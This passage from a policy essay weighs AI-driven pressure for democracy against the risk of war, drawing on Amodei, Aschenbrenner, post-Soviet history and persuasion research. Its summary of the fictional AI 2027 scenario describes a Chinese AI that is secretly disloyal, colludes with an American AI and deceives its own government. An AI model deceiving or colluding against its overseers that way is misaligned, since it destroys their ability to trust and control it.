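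### What Amodei changed in 2026

By January 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on containing autocracies than on winning them over. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns that AI could remove an old limit on repression, because dictators could replace people who sometimes refuse orders with machines that might not. He also fears that a country with a large enough lead in AI could overpower all the others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.

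He therefore keeps the coalition, the chip controls and the goal of military superiority. He adds that democracies should be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which goes further than anything in his 2024 essay. He does not explain the phrase, which could mean anything from exposing a surveillance program to organizing a coup. His list of defenses against autocracy no longer includes AI tools for dissidents or the offer of shared benefits.

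He says the coalition should defend its members, contain autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression, which is a narrower goal than regime change. He also mentions an "even stronger version" of his position, that AI will make autocracy unacceptable as a form of government, much as the Industrial Revolution made feudalism unworkable. But he presents this only as a possible view and proposes no policy based on it.

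Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He would allow fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, but only with great care and strong safeguards. His main worry about the weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

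These limits mostly protect people who already live in democracies, though the limit on propaganda partly protects others too. Amodei would like an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, and thinks some cases of AI-driven mass propaganda should count as crimes against humanity. A government that accepted this would find it hard to justify a covert campaign to change the minds of another country's citizens, but it could still sabotage that country's government.

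*Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which Amodei wrote later in the year, again proposes incentives for joining the coalition. Members would share chips with one another but deny them to adversaries, defend one another, and help AI's economic benefits spread faster. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei would start with democracies and gradually admit "less naturally aligned" countries that met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

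The main political standard for members is rejecting AI-powered repression. They would need safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data. He does not list competitive elections as a condition, so an autocracy that gave up the most repressive uses of AI might qualify, although he does not say so directly. He expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that refuse.

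Amodei's proposal is similar to the European Union's offer of membership, except that the EU requires applicants to be stable democracies. His coalition could reward a ruler for limited reforms without making him risk his job. That lowers the chance of a dangerous transition, but also of any transition at all.

Anthropic's policy proposals are more modest than those in the first essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *2028* (2026), the company calls for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese firms that copy the abilities of American models by collecting their outputs. It thinks these steps could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Democracies could use the lead to set the rules for AI, and Washington would have more leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. Anthropic says it hopes for peaceful relations with China,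 and it does not call for regime change there. The company also supplies AI to the US military and intelligence services, so it has a commercial interest in some of the policies it and Amodei recommend.

### Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere

Aschenbrenner wants a similar lead but for a different purpose. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will be as decisive as the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. He thinks a lead of a year or two could give one side complete dominance, even over an opponent with nuclear weapons.

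He would like the democracies to be about two years ahead, partly for safety. A country with a comfortable lead could pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure it could control its systems, while one that was only two months ahead would probably continue.

Once it was clear that the United States would win, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs. He does not propose to democratize China, and the guarantee would rule out any attempt to do so.

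The promise is hard to reconcile with his own fears about dictatorship. He warns that a ruler with a robotic army and police force would never have to worry about a coup or rebellion, and so might rule forever. His deal could protect the democracies from such a ruler but leave that ruler's citizens with less chance of replacing him.

### The revolution in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and the revolution happens in the "slowdown" ending. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, slows down to make its AI safe and later regains its lead over DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In February 2028, OpenBrain's AI gives the US president three options. He can do nothing, make a deal with China, or race ahead until the United States can crush China militarily or destroy it from the inside. He chooses to race, although China might respond with war, possibly nuclear war.

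In July the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty. DeepCent's system secretly has no loyalty to China, and its main goal is to gain resources in space. It would let the American system replace the Chinese government with a US puppet government in exchange for a few percent more of those resources. The Chinese leadership hears only about a peace treaty, while the White House gets an accurate report of the whole discussion.

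Pro-democracy protests spread across China in about 2030, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then democratic elections. The two AI systems have been planning this for years. Similar events happen in other countries, and governments join a world federation that is officially part of the United Nations but obviously under US control.

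Kokotajlo and his colleagues present the scenario as a forecast, as the title of one appendix indicates, and do not recommend it. If the regime change in China did happen this way, it would be covert and foreign-imposed, since an American AI system helps to plan it. China would also seem to go straight from autocracy to democracy, without the halfway stage that worries Mansfield and Snyder.

But the scenario assumes that outcome and covers the transition in a single sentence. It leaves out who commands the Chinese army after the coup, what becomes of the Communist Party's roughly 100 million members, and whether the losers accept the election results. New politicians competing for votes might well try to take a harder line on Taiwan than their rivals. Free elections would also make it hard to keep China as a US puppet state, because voters could choose a government that refused to take orders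 from Washington. The scenario avoids these problems only if superhuman AI can manage the politics of a country of 1.4 billion people.

The scenario has readers in China too. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that people there could open the website without software to get around censorship, but that Chinese-language reports on the scenario left out politically sensitive material such as the coup and the democratic revolution.

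### How coercive are the means?

These works cover methods ranging from trade to armed force. The table lists them roughly from least to most coercive.

| Means | Example | Pressure on the autocratic government |
|---|---|---|
| Example and trade | Amodei's coalition shares chips and economic benefits among its members | It falls behind if it stays outside |
| Uncensored information | Amodei's AI services that autocracies cannot block or monitor | It loses control of what people can learn |
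| Help to opposition movements | The AI version of Popović | Its opponents become better organized |
| Persuasion campaigns | In *AI 2027*, an AI that could outdo the CIA at mass influence campaigns | Foreigners shape public opinion, perhaps secretly |
| Cyber operations | In *AI 2027*, US attacks that slow China's AI progress by 40 percent | Its systems fail or work against it |
| Military threat | The superiority that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want | It faces defeat if it resists |

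The order is approximate. Trade becomes pressure when a coalition withholds something a country badly needs, and every version of Amodei's plan withholds advanced chips. A small cyber operation may do less harm than a strict embargo.

It would also be hard to provide uncensored information without helping the opposition. Amodei thinks democracies probably don't need to spread propaganda, only to defend against attacks and keep information flowing. But an AI service that answers a student's questions about history could also advise her on organizing a general strike. The foreign government that provided it might honestly describe it as a source of information, while the ruler might see it as an attempt to overthrow him.

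Once the regime began to weaken, an ambitious nationalist or a separatist militia could ask such an assistant for advice on winning supporters, too. Amodei expects an AI built in the right way to give advocates of freedom an advantage. That may be true against a dictator, but it is less obvious how an AI should choose between rival movements that all claim to speak for the people.

### What governments have done so far

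No government has carried out anything like Amodei's full plan. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, Philipp Dubach found that no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed by May 2026 and that US controls on chip exports had loosened.

The closest thing to a coalition is Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain. The group is not organized around democracy. It includes Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959, but not Canada or the European Union, according to CEPA's *Pax Silica*. CEPA also points to a contradiction in US policy, because Washington wants its partners to coordinate their export controls but has let NVIDIA sell advanced H200 chips to China in return for a 25 percent fee. Making exceptions for the coalition's leader will make it harder for the group to isolate any country.

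However, the United States has reportedly used AI in operations against two autocratic governments. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Maduro in Venezuela and in the strikes on Iran, where they used it to assess intelligence and identify targets, among other things.

Planning a raid or choosing targets is ordinary military work, very different from helping a country become a democracy. The raid removed Venezuela's leader but left most of his government in place, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Trump's appeal to Iranians to take control of their country gave them no organization or plan for elections. Neither operation is evidence that AI makes a transition easier or safer.

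The two operations also show that Amodei's limits do little to restrict regime change. In early 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither restriction would prevent a government from using AI to help overthrow a foreign leader, as long as people still made the decisions to fire.

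### The case against seeking a lead

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy would fail even on its own terms, because it is against the national security interests of the United States, whatever one thinks of China or democracy. If the two countries race to build AI that matches humans at everything, he expects both to lose to the machines. A lead helps a government only if it can control the AI it has built, so if no government can, it matters little which country builds it first.

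Aschenbrenner would reply that a lead gives the leading country time to solve the problem of control. That depends largely on whether the country would slow down to use it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. He also points out that tighter chip controls would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding mainly criticizes Anthropic's paper on 2028. He rejects the idea that the world must choose between American leadership and the spread of authoritarian AI. He also doubts that a new AI capability could change the military balance within weeks. His research on earlier technologies suggests that such changes usually take much longer. Armies, for example, needed decades to make full use of electricity. He accepts that AI could be different, especially if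 it speeds up its own development. But if he is right about the timing, a lead of a year or two would give democracies much less power over autocracies than Amodei and Aschenbrenner expect.

Ding also recalls the "Internet Freedom" agenda, the American hope that an open internet would spread democracy. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who note that the internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran and conclude that Chinese technology is equally unlikely to make other countries authoritarian. The same history is also evidence against Amodei's hope that uncensored AI will weaken dictators. Amodei would answer that those governments learned to censor the internet but would lack the technical ability to block a more advanced AI.

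Other critics worry that seeking a lead would itself cause a war. *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in Arena Magazine, praises much of Amodei's work but finds his geopolitical plan badly underspecified, because it is not clear how quickly better AI would turn into better weapons, or how China and other countries would react to an open plan for American dominance. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by describing AI as a struggle for national survival, Aschenbrenner helps to create the dangerous rivalry that he claims only to describe. *Panda vs. Eagle* accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but concludes that cooperation with China would serve American interests better.

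None of these objections concerns what happens inside an autocracy once it starts to open up. The war feared in the Arena Magazine article would come while the democracies were still pursuing their lead, before any regime had changed. Mansfield and Snyder's theory is about a war that could come afterward, even if the pressure worked and the democracies kept their AI under control. A critic could accept everything Amodei says about the lead and still ask who would govern a country like Russia in the first five years after its regime gave way.

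A rival proposal avoids that question because it does not call for regime change. *The Coalition* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for a defensive alliance to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It compares this alliance to past ones in which former enemies joined forces against an urgent common threat. China could join without becoming a democracy or giving up its rivalry with the United States on other matters.

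## Would the historical record apply to AI pressure on Russia or China?

The historical record applies only loosely to Russia and China. No foreign power has ever imposed a new government on a nuclear-armed state, and most governments that outsiders have overthrown were far weaker than the intervener. No autocracy has yet faced a rival with a commanding lead in AI. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the nearest precedent for a transition in a nuclear-armed great power. The evidence on AI comes from experiments on persuasion and studies of surveillance, and applying it to a future transition takes a good deal of inference.

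### The Soviet collapse

Mikhail Gorbachev began to open up the Soviet system in the late 1980s because he hoped to save it. Hard-liners attempted a coup in August 1991, and by the end of the year the country had split into 15 states. The United States had competed with the Soviet Union for decades but did not plan its breakup. Less than three weeks before the coup, President George H. W. Bush warned Ukrainians in Kyiv against "suicidal nationalism".

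Several wars accompanied or followed the break-up, and Soviet or Russian forces played some part in all of them.

| Place | Main fighting | What it was about | Role of Soviet or Russian forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh | 1988–1994 | Armenian control of a region of Azerbaijan | Armed both sides at different times |
| South Ossetia and Abkhazia | 1991–1993 | Separation from Georgia | Some units helped the separatists |
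| Transnistria | 1992 | Separation from Moldova | An army stationed there intervened for the separatists |
| Tajikistan | 1992–1997 | Control of the government | Supported the government |
| Chechnya | 1994–1996 and from 1999 | Separation from Russia | Fought the war directly |

Most of these were civil wars, which is consistent with the research on mixed regimes and collapsing states. Tens of thousands died in Tajikistan and in Chechnya. The Correlates of War project lists only the later stage of the Karabakh war, between Armenia and Azerbaijan, as a war between states.

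Nationalism won support in Russia in the 1990s, but its targets were mostly inside the country. Russia did not fight Ukraine, although Russian politicians had an obvious nationalist cause in Sevastopol, the Ukrainian port that was home to the Black Sea Fleet. Russia's parliament laid claim to the city in July 1993, but President Boris Yeltsin disowned the vote. That December the party of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, an extreme nationalist, came first in the party-list vote for a new parliament with about 23 percent. Yeltsin sent the army into Chechnya a year later. When a second Chechen war began in 1999, the approval rating of the new prime minister, Vladimir Putin, rose from about 31 percent in August to over 80 percent by January 2000.

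Russia's largest wars against other states came much later, in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine from 2014, after Putin had restored autocratic rule. They fall outside the period Mansfield and Snyder's theory covers. One could blame them on the failure of Russian democracy or on the chaotic attempt to create it, and the sequence of events fits both explanations.

### What happened to the nuclear weapons

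The Soviet break-up left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The last three became the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers, according to *With Courage and Persistence*, a history by DTRA, the US defense agency that helped dismantle the arsenal. Ukraine alone had more than 1,900 warheads, according to the Wilson Center's *Nonproliferation*, although Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them.

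Control of the arsenal had already been in doubt during the August coup, when the plotters held Gorbachev at his holiday home and cut his communications. US senator Sam Nunn later asked him whether he had lost command of the nuclear forces. Gorbachev did not answer, and Nunn took his silence as a yes, according to a brochure from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2012), which Nunn co-founded.

In the Lisbon Protocol of 1992, the four states agreed that every weapon would be sent to Russia or destroyed, and that the three other than Russia would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states, according to ADST's *Making the World a Safer Place* (2014). Nunn and fellow senator Richard Lugar had meanwhile persuaded Congress to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. In 1994 an American team removed 600 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium from Kazakhstan. By 1996 all three states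 had given up their weapons, and by 2001 Congress had allocated about $4 billion to disarmament and nonproliferation in the former Soviet states, according to NTI.

The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* criticizes the program as a Pentagon bureaucracy that had achieved relatively little. The political bargain was probably more important than the aid. Ukraine, for instance, also received compensation and a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014, so a government that inherited nuclear weapons in a future break-up would have more reason to keep them.

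The program also relied on cooperation from the officers who guarded the weapons. They had not lost a war to the United States, and many of them badly needed the money. It is hard to say whether Russian or Chinese officers would cooperate as readily with a foreign coalition that had just forced their government out.

Nuclear weapons should make Russia and China less likely than most states to be attacked by neighbors during a transition. Italy and the Balkan states attacked the Ottoman Empire while it was weak, but nobody invaded Russia in the 1990s, even though its army struggled to capture Grozny, the Chechen capital. Nuclear weapons would also protect a nationalist government that started a limited war, as Pakistan's did at Kargil.

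### A democratizing China

Mansfield and Snyder's findings call into question the US policy of pressing China to democratize, according to the Cato Institute notice for their book. Their theory could plausibly apply to Taiwan. New parties in a democratizing China would compete for voters who have learned at school and from state media that Taiwan belongs to China. To look patriotic, a party could promise to get it back, and its rivals might not dare to disagree.

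Their statistics are less clear about China than their theory is. In their main model, an incomplete transition adds no risk of war in a state with average or above-average domestic concentration. China's central government is very powerful now, but it might not remain so during a transition. If its concentration score fell to 4, the model implies a yearly risk of war of about 14 percent for a major power, compared with about 8 percent without a transition. The model is based on few wars, so these numbers only illustrate how much the risk depends on whether central institutions survive.

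Taiwan is the most interesting counterexample. *Factional conflict and militant nationalism in democratizing states* (2001), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, argues that democratization there strengthened the central government and eventually produced a broad consensus on independence and national identity. It also finds that relations with the mainland became more predictable. This somewhat overstates the change, since China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, before the island's first direct presidential election, though no war followed. Taiwan's dependence on American protection also gave its politicians a strong reason to be careful, whereas a democratizing China would have no protector to restrain it.

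Estimates of Chinese public support for a war over Taiwan vary widely. Taiwan Insight's *Support for Armed Unification with Taiwan among Chinese Urbanites* (2021) cites a 2013 survey that found 6 percent in favor of armed unification and a 2016 survey that found 85.1 percent. Differences in how the question was worded may explain some of the gap, because many people support force only under certain conditions.

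Liu and Li (2023), in *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan*, found that 55 percent of respondents would support a full-scale war to take Taiwan. A third of the 1,824 respondents opposed it, as Wong reported in the *South China Morning Post*. But milder policies, including keeping the status quo, were about as popular as war, and only 1 percent of respondents rejected everything except war. Raymond Kuo of the RAND Corporation told the *Taipei Times* (2023) that real support might be as low as 25 percent, partly because people censor themselves.

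*Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) has the latest figures. In a pilot survey in the summer of 2025, 51 percent agreed that China should not use force to unify with Taiwan under any circumstances, and 29 percent disagreed. In a larger survey of 2,506 people that ended on January 1, 2026, 38 percent agreed and 45 or 47 percent disagreed (the brief gives both figures). Opinion may have hardened, but two surveys a few months apart are weak evidence of a trend.

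If Taiwan formally declared independence, 81 percent of the same people would support limited attacks on its offshore islands, but only 32 percent would support a full-scale attack. Half thought force would only make the problem worse, twice as many as disagreed.

Richer and better-educated people were less likely to rule out force. A quarter of the highest earners ruled it out, compared with 54 percent of the lowest, although both groups were small. Qi (2021) found a similar pattern in a 2019 survey, with stronger support for armed unification among educated, well-paid and urban people and among Communist Party members. New parties would probably court these people first, especially if the early elections were not fully open.

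Public opinion therefore does not settle the debate. A cautious public is not evidence against Mansfield and Snyder's argument, which is about how politicians can use existing feelings. The support for attacking the offshore islands would give a politician a popular way to look tough, and such an attack could easily grow into a larger war. But Liu and Li found that worries about casualties, the economy and American intervention reduce support for force, and a freer press could discuss all three.

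### Persuasion and the press

AI would give nationalist politicians a much better tool for persuasion than their predecessors had, but their opponents would have it too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 19 AI models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The most persuasive ordinary model moved people's opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

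The researchers estimated that an AI system optimized for persuasion in every way they tested would move opinion by 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent of its factual claims would be inaccurate. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model to be as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A minor party or a militia could therefore run its own persuasive AI without any developer's permission.

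Chatbots also persuade people more effectively than conventional campaigning does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared them with video advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. A chatbot raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper tuition at state colleges by about 20 percentage points, while an advertisement raised it by 13.5.

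For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI still had an advantage over debaters who had been coached, but lost it when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. Much of AI's strength seems to come from the amount of information it can produce.

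Outbidding depends on people's actions as well as their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a short conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This is worrying for a transition because a nationalist movement may not need to convert anyone if it can bring its existing sympathizers into the streets. Democrats could mobilize their own supporters in the same way.

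All these experiments took place in Britain or the United States, with people who were paid for their attention. Signing a petition is also much easier than joining a militia. None of the experiments tested what happens when several parties use persuasive AI against each other for months, the situation that matters most here. If every party has it, the effects might largely cancel out, or politicians might have to make ever more extreme appeals to get noticed.

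Control over the most popular chatbots could matter more than any single campaign. Snyder's warning about partial monopolies of the press could also apply to these chatbots. A country in transition could have dozens of competing news sites while most people get their answers from the same two or three AI systems.

Those systems might also carry the old regime's views into the new one. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training dataset matched text from Chinese state-coordinated media, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. After they trained one model further on as few as 6,400 documents of such material, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models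 were also more favorable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom, though this is only a correlation.

Chinese models also restrict political organizing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country involved. The Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. They were especially likely to refuse to help organize collective action, even peaceful action in support of the government. If these restrictions outlasted the regime, they would hinder nationalist rallies and democratic parties alike. Whoever took over the developers could then decide which side to help, and control of those companies might become as valuable as control of the television station was in Belgrade.

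AI could also reduce the risk of war. Persuasion research includes evidence that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, so a widely trusted and independent assistant might expose an invented foreign threat faster than a weak press could. Whether this would outweigh the risks depends on who controls the assistant and whether people believe it, and nobody has tested that in a country in transition.

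### Stronger police, but what about courts?

AI helps governments repress protest, though less completely than many people fear. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of unrest in China since the early 2010s with police purchases of facial recognition, and found that local police bought more of it after protests. The researchers tested whether the technology worked by using weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favored protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology than where they had bought less. Police forces that bought more also hired fewer officers and moved toward skilled desk jobs.

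Wright (2020) likewise found that digital repression lowers the risk of protest in dictatorships. Yet Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that public dissent in China has continued to rise. Protests against COVID lockdowns spread across China in 2022 despite heavy surveillance and censorship. These findings are compatible, because surveillance can prevent some protests while grievances produce others.

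Repression also makes it harder for a government to know what people think. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a study of Chinese censorship that calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Frightened people hide their opinions, so the data used to train a censorship system become less informative. The study found that the system's accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people revealed their true preferences. An AI-supported regime might therefore look stable until shortly before it fell, leaving outsiders little time to prepare.

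The greatest risk may be in countries halfway between autocracy and democracy. China built its surveillance system over decades and supports it with a huge network of local officials, but Carrozza and colleagues argue that weaker governments can now buy much of the technology ready-made. Eleven African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to research cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026). Such systems are hard to remove once they are tied to national identity databases, so a new government may inherit them.

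That inheritance could make the first election after a dictatorship more dangerous. Suppose Norvania's dictator leaves behind a network that can identify anyone at a demonstration. Whichever party wins the election will control the network, and the losers will know it can be used to track them. They would have more reason to reject the result, or to seize the network before the winner takes control. This is an inference, but it follows the same logic as the finding that clean elections need capable courts and parliaments to keep the peace.

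There is much less evidence about AI in courts, tax offices and electoral commissions than in the police. Digital services can help a state keep working under stress. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukrainians could still use a government app, Diia, for identity documents and emergency payments. More capable AI might do far more of this work and replace officials who had fled or been dismissed. But Diia had a functioning government behind it, and an AI system that can process tax returns and summarize court cases still cannot make the army accept an unwelcome verdict.

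In a state in transition, AI may strengthen the police and the army well before it strengthens the institutions that settle political disputes. Mansfield and Snyder's theory suggests that this imbalance is dangerous. AI would reduce the danger only if it also made courts and elections more trustworthy.

### A transition in months

A large AI lead could bring a regime down quickly, but people would still need time to learn whether they could trust its replacement. AI might draft a constitution, register voters and train officials within months. Consolidating a democracy takes longer because it depends on what people expect their opponents to do. A party learns that it can safely lose an election mainly by losing one and surviving, which usually takes at least one full term in office, even with AI's help.

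Ward and Gleditsch's finding that rapid transitions are riskier gives some reason for concern, but a later test by Bernhard and colleagues did not support it for war. Their data also contain few cases as fast as an AI-driven collapse. Speed could even help if the country reached full democracy before nationalist politicians had time to organize. It would be worse if the old regime disappeared in a few months but the rest of the transition still took years, as it usually does.

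East Germany shows that a very fast transition can succeed. The Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the country held a free election the following March, and it joined West Germany in October. But East Germans took over West Germany's constitution, currency and courts instead of having to build a new state, and thousands of West German officials came to help run the ministries.

### Several autocracies at once

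A coalition with a large AI lead would probably pressure many autocracies at once. The three useful precedents for governments weakening together turned out very differently.

In 1848 revolutions spread from Sicily to Paris, Vienna and Berlin in about two months. King Charles Albert of Piedmont granted a constitution in early March and went to war with Austria less than three weeks later, while Austria faced its own revolution. He had an excited nationalist public and a weakened opponent, so his war fits both Mansfield and Snyder's theory and the idea that states attack weakened rivals. Prussian troops also fought Denmark over the duchy of Schleswig. In 1849 Russia, which had no revolution, sent nearly 200,000 soldiers to help Austria crush Hungary.

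In 1989 communist governments fell across eastern Europe within months, with serious bloodshed only in Romania. Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks, and rich neighboring democracies were ready to help. The Arab uprisings of 2011 had neither advantage. Libya, Syria and Yemen all had civil wars, and Iran, Russia, Turkey and the United States each sent forces to Syria. Fighters returning from Libya with looted weapons helped start a rebellion in Mali the next year.

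The behavior of outside powers seems to explain much of the difference. If Russia and China weakened together, neither could crush a democratic movement in a neighboring country, which is an advantage over 1849. But they also couldn't protect or restrain their allies. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons and relies on Chinese trade, might face its own crisis in the same months, as might Belarus and the states of Central Asia.

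Any coalition would struggle to help all these countries at once. NATO sent about 60,000 peacekeepers to Bosnia, which had roughly four million people. At the same ratio, Russia would need more than two million peacekeepers and China about 21 million. No coalition has that many soldiers, so a plan to stabilize either country would have to rely on local forces or machines.

### The optimistic case

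Supporters of an AI lead could answer that earlier interveners were never strong enough to keep the peace after regime change. A dominant coalition could guarantee the new state's borders and defeat any attacker within days. The state's neighbors would have no reason to strike while it was weak, and its government would not need to build up its army out of fear. The coalition would also defend those neighbors, which could restrain the new government.

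This would remove much of the temptation to gamble on a war. An embattled president who picked a fight would only look foolish if everyone knew the coalition would stop him at once. Nationalist politicians could still make speeches about lost territory but would find it much harder to act on them.

The coalition could also reduce the motives for nationalism within the country. If AI made the coalition as rich as its supporters expect, it could pay generous pensions to generals and party officials who gave up power. It could keep wages paid and the electricity on while the new state established itself, and its AI systems could do much of the routine work of government until local officials were ready. With millions of capable AI workers, it might avoid the breakdown in basic services that Iraq suffered.

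If all of this worked, the historical rates of war and failure would be of little use for predicting the future. East Germany is the best precedent, since it had a powerful protector, secure borders and a rich partner that helped run the state. But that partner, West Germany, had about four times East Germany's population, the same language and a constitution that most East Germans were happy to adopt. China has no equivalent partner. Taiwan, the only Chinese-speaking democracy, has about 23 million people, compared with China's 1.4 billion.

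The optimistic case is also stronger for wars between states than for civil wars. A guarantee of borders would not settle who should govern inside them, and the coalition would first have to decide which borders to guarantee. If it protected Taiwan's independence, nationalists in China would say that foreigners had divided the country. If it protected Russia's existing borders, it might have to help Moscow against a separatist republic. Rivals could also easily portray a government as a puppet if it relied on foreign AI to run its ministries.

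The outcome would also depend on whether the coalition kept its promises. Ukraine's experience shows that a written assurance from powerful states may not prevent an invasion. The coalition might have the power to enforce a settlement for decades but lose interest after its members' next elections. An autocracy that expected to fall behind might also attack before the coalition became dominant.

### Who would command the weapons?

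If authority splits during a transition, AI-enabled weapons could be harder to keep under control than nuclear ones. Russia came close to such a split in September 1993. Yeltsin dissolved parliament, which responded by naming his vice president, Alexander Rutskoi, acting president. For about two weeks, both men claimed to be the lawful commander of the world's largest nuclear arsenal. The army hesitated before taking Yeltsin's side, and its tanks shelled the parliament building on October 4.

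Human reluctance has often decided such crises. The coup of August 1991 failed partly because members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that today's surveillance systems still need people to make arrests, and that those people can shirk or defect. Autonomous weapons could remove that check. A general with the right access codes might not need to persuade thousands of soldiers that he was the legitimate commander.

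What happened next would depend on how the weapons were built. If one office could lock everyone else out, whoever seized it might win within hours, and the country could return straight to dictatorship. If several commanders had working copies of the software, each faction could end up with its own robotic army. If the foreign coalition also had secret access, it could choose the winner, but few people in the country would then accept the new government as their own.

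The methods that worked on the Soviet arsenal would only partly work on AI-enabled weapons. Inspectors could count warheads and watch workers cut up missiles, and Ukraine could not easily make a new warhead from the ones it gave up. Inspectors today could count drones and inspect data centers, but they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the software. Any equivalent of the Nunn-Lugar program would also have to find work for the engineers who knew how to use that software. The original program became law only two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, and the last weapons did not leave the other three states until 1996. Those weapons stayed under fairly reliable control in the meantime, but with AI-enabled weapons a delay of even a few weeks might be too long.

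## Do the risks count decisively against pressing for democracy?

The risk of war is a strong argument against forcing a transition on a heavily armed autocracy, but it does not rule out every kind of pressure. Whether pressure is worth the risk depends largely on how likely it is to produce a lasting democracy, and on how much more peaceful that democracy would be than the autocracy it replaced.

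### The objection

A critic of using an AI lead to spread democracy could argue as follows:

1. Incomplete transitions raise the risk of war.
2. Outside pressure often produces incomplete transitions.
3. The main targets, Russia and China, are heavily armed.
4. Pressing them toward democracy may therefore cause more war than it prevents.

In *Prone to Violence*, Mansfield and Snyder (2005) made a similar argument against the Bush administration's claim that promoting democracy in the Islamic world and China would make the United States safer. They put the risk of war for states with weak institutions and incomplete transitions to democracy at four times that of other states.

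The evidence for the premises is uneven. Narang and Nelson showed that the link between incomplete transitions and external war depends on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire, though the evidence linking such transitions to smaller disputes and civil war is stronger. Military intervention by democracies has often led to incomplete transitions, but nobody has shown that trade pressure or uncensored information does the same. Russia and China are heavily armed, and a war between either of them and another nuclear power could be catastrophic.

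Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that pressure causes more war than it prevents, because autocracies also go to war. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 under a ruler who had been in power for two decades. A transition might bring one more war in the next five years and prevent two in the following thirty. The critic therefore has to compare the wars a transition adds with those a lasting democracy would avoid.

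### A break-even calculation

Suppose a coalition is deciding whether to press Norvania, a stable autocracy, toward democracy. Let *a* be the yearly risk of war under autocracy, *b* the yearly risk during the transition, and *c* the yearly risk once democracy is consolidated. The transition lasts *T* years, and the comparison covers those years and the *H* years that follow. Norvania consolidates its democracy with probability *p*. If it fails, it returns to autocracy and a yearly risk of *a*.

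If the coalition leaves Norvania alone, the expected number of wars is a(T + H). If it applies pressure, the expected number is:

Tb + pHc + (1 − p)Ha

Subtracting one from the other shows that pressure reduces the expected number of wars only if:

T(b − a) < pH(a − c)

The left side is the number of extra wars the transition brings. The right side is the chance of getting a lasting democracy, multiplied by the number of wars it would avoid.

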